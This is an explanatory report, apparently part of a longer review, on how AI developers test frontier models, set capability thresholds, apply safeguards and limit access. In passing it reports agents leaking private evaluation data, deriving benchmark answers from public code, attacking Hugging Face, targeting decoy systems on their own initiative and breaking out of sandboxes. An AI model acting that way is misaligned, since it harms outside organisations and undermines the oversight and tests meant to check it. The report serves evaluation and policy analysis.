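Testing organisations are also targets for theft. METR reports that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in March 2026, and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Agents can also leak material, as some did during the Hugging Face incident when they copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

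Publishing a benchmark lets outside researchers check it, but agents can use the same information. In *ExploitGym*, agents could work out the flags from the public code, even though the flags were newly generated. Designers could publish the tasks but keep secret whatever generates the answers.

The danger of publishing a task depends on what it adds to public knowledge. A description of a flaw repaired years ago adds very little. A working exploit adds much more, and an input that triggers the flaw may too, if none was public before. Deciding whether to publish records of incidents is similar. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI attack so others could study it, but initially withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

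### Testers and computer-misuse law

Whether someone has broken a hacking law depends mainly on whether they had permission and what they knew. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorisation. An agent is not a legal person, so a court would have to consider the people who ran it.

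A tester who reasonably thought the environment was sealed would probably lack the knowledge or intent that these offences require. Deliberately giving an agent internet access is harder to defend, but it doesn't establish that the tester meant the agent to enter someone else's system. Live monitoring makes tests safer but also makes it harder for testers to claim ignorance. A tester's position would be much worse if staff saw the agent attack a real company and let it continue.

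The organisations harmed could also sue for negligence, which may not require proof that anyone intended the attack. A court might ask whether the tester should have foreseen it. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, wrote after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that the two cases did not establish an industry pattern but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Testers who repeat the same mistakes will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the result.

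A safe-harbour promise from an AI developer doesn't protect researchers from legal action by the owners of other systems. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions in other countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has long lacked a specific defence for such research. The Act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, so publishing working exploits with a benchmark could carry legal risk even if no agent left the test environment.

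## How developers turn results into a judgement of risk

After testing a model, a developer must use question scores, records of agents' work and perhaps a small human trial to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The large developers do this in broadly the same way. They define capability thresholds in advance, each describing a level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, and choose a set of tests for each threshold. Staff then weigh the results, decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and apply the safeguards for that level.

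Weighing the results is the hard part, because a threshold describes what someone could do with the model in the real world, and the tests measure something narrower. No formula converts a score of 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test into the chance that a novice could make a weapon, so someone has to judge that.

### The thresholds in use

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for weapons that someone has already developed and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

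OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the company's definition of Critical for cyber. The other OpenAI rows below follow the framework's April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's rows follow the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | Who acts | What the model makes possible |
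|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Designing and using novel ones without the rarest expertise |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with some relevant training | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or the model with laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process without people |
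| OpenAI High, cyber | Attackers, or the model | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | The model | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | People with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale |
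| Google DeepMind, cyber | Attackers in general | Additional harm on a severe scale through high-impact attacks |

In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their lower threshold (Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High) to uplift for novices and their higher one (CB-2, Critical) to uplift for experts. A trial with novices therefore gives evidence about the lower threshold but very little about the higher one. OpenAI's cyber levels depend more on how much the model can do by itself and how well defended its targets are.

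Google DeepMind defines its thresholds in terms of harm, so its staff also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how often they would succeed. To allow for error, the company sets alert levels on its tests below the threshold, which also gives it time to prepare safeguards.

None of these definitions puts a number on words such as "significantly", and companies can change the definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision can make a vague threshold clearer, but if a company makes one just as its models approach the threshold, outsiders will reasonably question whether the threshold was set in advance.

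### Safeguards when nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the model, Claude Opus 4, had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". Anthropic added stronger security and systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests, and kept the option of relaxing these measures if further tests were reassuring.

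This is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it can't show that the model has not. It makes sense when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a museum suspects that the roof over one gallery may leak. Closing the gallery for a day costs $2,000, and a leak would do $200,000 of damage to the paintings. The museum should close the gallery if

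chance of a leak × $200,000 > $2,000

which is true whenever the chance is above 1%. An inspector who is 95% sure that the roof is sound should still recommend closing. In the same way, a developer doesn't need to think a model is probably dangerous before it adds safeguards.

Saturated tests push developers towards precaution because new models no longer fail them, and only a fail could rule out the danger. Suppose 99% of models that could really help a weapon-maker would pass a certain quiz, and so would 90% of models that merely know a lot of biology. A fail would cut the odds that a model is dangerous by 90%, but a pass would raise them by only 10%. Once every new model passes, the quiz is almost useless for judging risk. Anthropic explains its decision on Opus 4 in much the same way, saying that improving scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic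 science background. A harder test or a human trial might settle the question, but seldom in time for the release.

Besides burdening users, precaution can make risk classifications less informative. If a company can't rule out danger in any of its models, they all get the same classification, and readers can't use it to tell a model that barely raised concern from one that alarmed every expert who tried it.

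### Known and novel weapons in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

The evidence for CB-1 had built up over earlier models. Opus 4 had improved at advising novices. Mythos Preview could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time, according to *CB Threat Models*, and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift on its main measure, is some evidence against CB-1, but it tested 2025 models. Anthropic can accept CB-1 on imperfect evidence because, if it is wrong, it will only have kept some unnecessary safeguards.

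Wrongly ruling out CB-2 could leave a very dangerous model with too little protection, so ruling it out requires better evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, finds that the conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical guidance with an appropriate degree of confidence. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including one on modelling and designing RNA sequences. The company acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2 but did not apply the precautionary rule it had used for Opus 4. The safeguards already in place for CB-1 may make that decision easier to defend, though filters that stop a novice may not stop a well-resourced team.

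Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from its system card. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders have never given a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The model also overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

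If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made people about seven times faster. That would be substantial uplift for experts, but the figure is a guess because the trial had no control arm. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days could also mean that participants wrote more ambitious reports. Since the model evidently does save experts time, the argument that it falls short of CB-2 depends on the low feasibility scores and the model's poor judgement.

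Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that the company did not specify what score would have changed it. He doubts that the method would catch when a model becomes dangerous, because each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last. This seems to me only partly right. If the scores keep rising, graders would presumably notice reports that scored 8 out of 10, but without a stated limit nobody knows whether a 5 would be enough to change the decision.

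A numerical threshold would settle a dispute about risk only if the company also stated how certain it had to be. For the automation of AI research, a separate risk area, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a 1.88-fold speed-up for a similar internal model, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the estimate is below two but the interval includes it, a company could argue that the model is below the threshold, while a critic could argue that nobody can rule out a doubling. A precautionary rule would settle such cases by requiring safeguards unless the whole interval is below the threshold.

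### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results.

OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring the model's written reasoning during training and testing. These precautions had to start inside the company because a model with these abilities can do damage before release, as other OpenAI models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

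On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley's set of known browser flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, used fewer tokens, and found and exploited two unreported flaws.

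Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These impressive results match the definition of Critical much more closely than a benchmark score does. But the definition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, without human intervention, while the announcement describes one browser and one operating system and doesn't specify how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same on other systems. Choosing the higher level was sensible, because underestimating the risk would have been much worse than overestimating it.

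The company released Astra despite the model's Critical status, after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. In tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model and watches higher-risk accounts more closely.

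The safeguards also had to stop the model from attacking systems on its own initiative. OpenAI set up decoy targets around the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Anthropic has reached a different conclusion about a model with some similar results. Mowshowitz writes that Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated *ExploitBench* and solved 341 of 869 tasks in *ExploitGym*. Anthropic still places it below the company's second cyber tier, which requires a model to conduct whole operations autonomously, develop novel attacks and adapt to stay inside a network. Both companies may be applying their own definitions correctly, but a lawmaker who compared only the official levels could wrongly infer that Astra was much more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

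### What outsiders can check

These decisions depend on judgements that the public mostly can't inspect. TIME pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic judges its own compliance with its policy and faces no penalty for breaking it beyond possible damage to its reputation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biology tests in Anthropic's published model documents, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. It also found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the results of those questions, because companies had published too little about their other tests. But developers now rely more heavily on these other tests, which include red-teaming and human trials.

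Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted account of the protections on Opus 4, leaves out information that could help attackers. It also leaves out proprietary information and preliminary analyses, and those omissions protect the company more than the public.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review based on public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human assessments, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

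The reviewers also suspect that the RNA design test understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens and two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimate that people received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. At the prices they quote, $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, the ratio would be 6 to 15, not counting the cost of the model's computing hardware. If a larger budget raised the model's score, one reason for ruling out CB-2 would be weaker.

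The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic gave outside organisations a version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. They recommend letting an outside assessor see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of how this can work. Such a review answers much of the objection about secrecy, because specialists can check the reasoning without publishing the dangerous details, though the public still has to trust the assessor.

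Reviewers with this access sometimes disagree with the company. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. The review did not cover biology or cyber.

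SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that developers often decide what outside evaluators may test, and that no rule requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biology tests for any model it buys or uses, and to offer legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. SecureBio would presumably gain work from such a rule, but its criticism is fair.

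Reviewers also need to check that safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not cover its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had classified its models cautiously, but the main safeguard that the classification was supposed to bring did not apply to these users.

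### Who gets the full model

Test results also affect who may use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first, and expanded the programme to roughly 200 in June.

SecureBio credits this decision with giving defenders time to find exposed systems, but calls it an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Everyone outside the programme had to wait. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), argues that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". His company has an interest in wider access, and 200 organisations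 that maintain widely used software can protect many people besides their own staff. But a small hospital that runs unusual software gains little from scans of other software.

In June, Anthropic began selling one model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations have to apply for access.

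Most of the conversations that filters of this kind block are harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million biology conversations come from people with harmful aims. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 3% of the others will stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 30,000 harmless ones. Reducing the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.5% would spare about 25,000 harmless conversations, and the filter might still catch the same 95 dangerous ones.

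Anthropic has been trying to make that kind of improvement. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell further with Fable 5.2, by about 40% for biology and 60% for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a university virologist must use an older model or apply for vetted access.

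In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work to apply through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Vetting lets a company keep strict filters for the public without denying the model to every specialist. Vetting suits a large laboratory with a legal department better than an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software. Some defenders can avoid separate verification because Anthropic lets its business customers use Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product.

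OpenAI similarly limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface will be stopped.

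Governments can impose much less targeted limits when they don't trust a model's safeguards. SecureBio says US officials worried in June that users could get round Fable's filters. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company shut off the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction, but defenders and researchers had lost access in the meantime.
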